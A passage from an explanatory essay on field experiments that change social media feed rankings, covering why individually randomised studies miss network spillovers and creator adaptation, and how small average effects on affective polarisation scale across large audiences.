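As with the bedtime reminders in China, the extension changed the recommender's estimate of people's interests, and their behaviour then changed too. Surveys found no effect on political participation, polarisation or belief in false claims. A simulation that treated the extra viewing as a change in political preferences would have been wrong.

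### What individual randomisation misses

All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left nearly everyone else's unchanged. When a platform adopts a new ranking, it usually changes a user's feed and their friends' feeds at the same time, and friends influence one another.

Suppose a new ranking directly changes each person's attitude by τ, and each person also takes on a fraction γ of the average change among their friends. If only a few people get the new ranking, their friends don't change, so an experiment measures τ. If everyone gets it, the total change Δ is given by

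Δ = τ + γΔ, so Δ = τ/(1 − γ).

With τ = 0.027 and γ = 0.5, the total effect is 0.054, twice the effect measured in the experiment. A bigger experiment doesn't solve the problem, because if half of everyone's friends have the new ranking, the people without it change too, and the difference between the groups is still τ.

Stray and colleagues expect friends to increase the effect, because less polarised people share less polarising content. That seems reasonable, but γ could be negative if people react against friends whose views have changed. Researchers could estimate γ by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same ranking, although they would have far fewer independent groups to compare.

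Creators and news organisations also adapt. If a platform starts to reward posts that appeal to both parties, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more of them. Some will probably learn to write posts that the software classifies as conciliatory but that aren't. An experiment on a few thousand readers gives creators no reason to do either. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of Guess and colleagues' study, which measured how people respond to existing posts but not how the recommender affects what people write.

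In a letter about the Meta experiments, Messing notes that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may also polarise people's networks. An experiment that only reorders posts from an existing network wouldn't detect this. The accounts people followed in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggest that the concern is justified, at least for X.

### A small average across a large audience

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small for an individual. A randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8% of the time. The 1.5-degree change would reduce the average gap in feelings between the parties from about 40 degrees to 38.5.

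Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so their rankings would reverse about two and a half years of growth. They also cite a review in which other methods reduced polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these were single encounters, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it in place.

Scaling an effect up to a large audience also scales up its uncertainty. Suppose 10 million people like those in Gauthier and colleagues' study switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm. The estimate of 5.5 points implies that 550,000 more of them would call the Trump investigations unacceptable, but the interval runs from 80,000 to about a million. We can't convert this into votes, because partisanship didn't change. We also can't apply it to everyone on X, since most users already have the algorithmic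 feed.

The average could also hide a small, highly susceptible group, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It would fall by 1.5 degrees if one person in 20 moved down 30 degrees and the rest stayed where they were. This matters because Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe.

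Researchers could look for such a group by comparing how widely attitudes vary with and without the new ranking. But if one person in 20 moved by 30 degrees, whatever their starting point, the standard deviation would rise only from about 35 degrees to 35.6. Stray and colleagues had 3,739 people in their final survey, which is probably too few to detect that increase.
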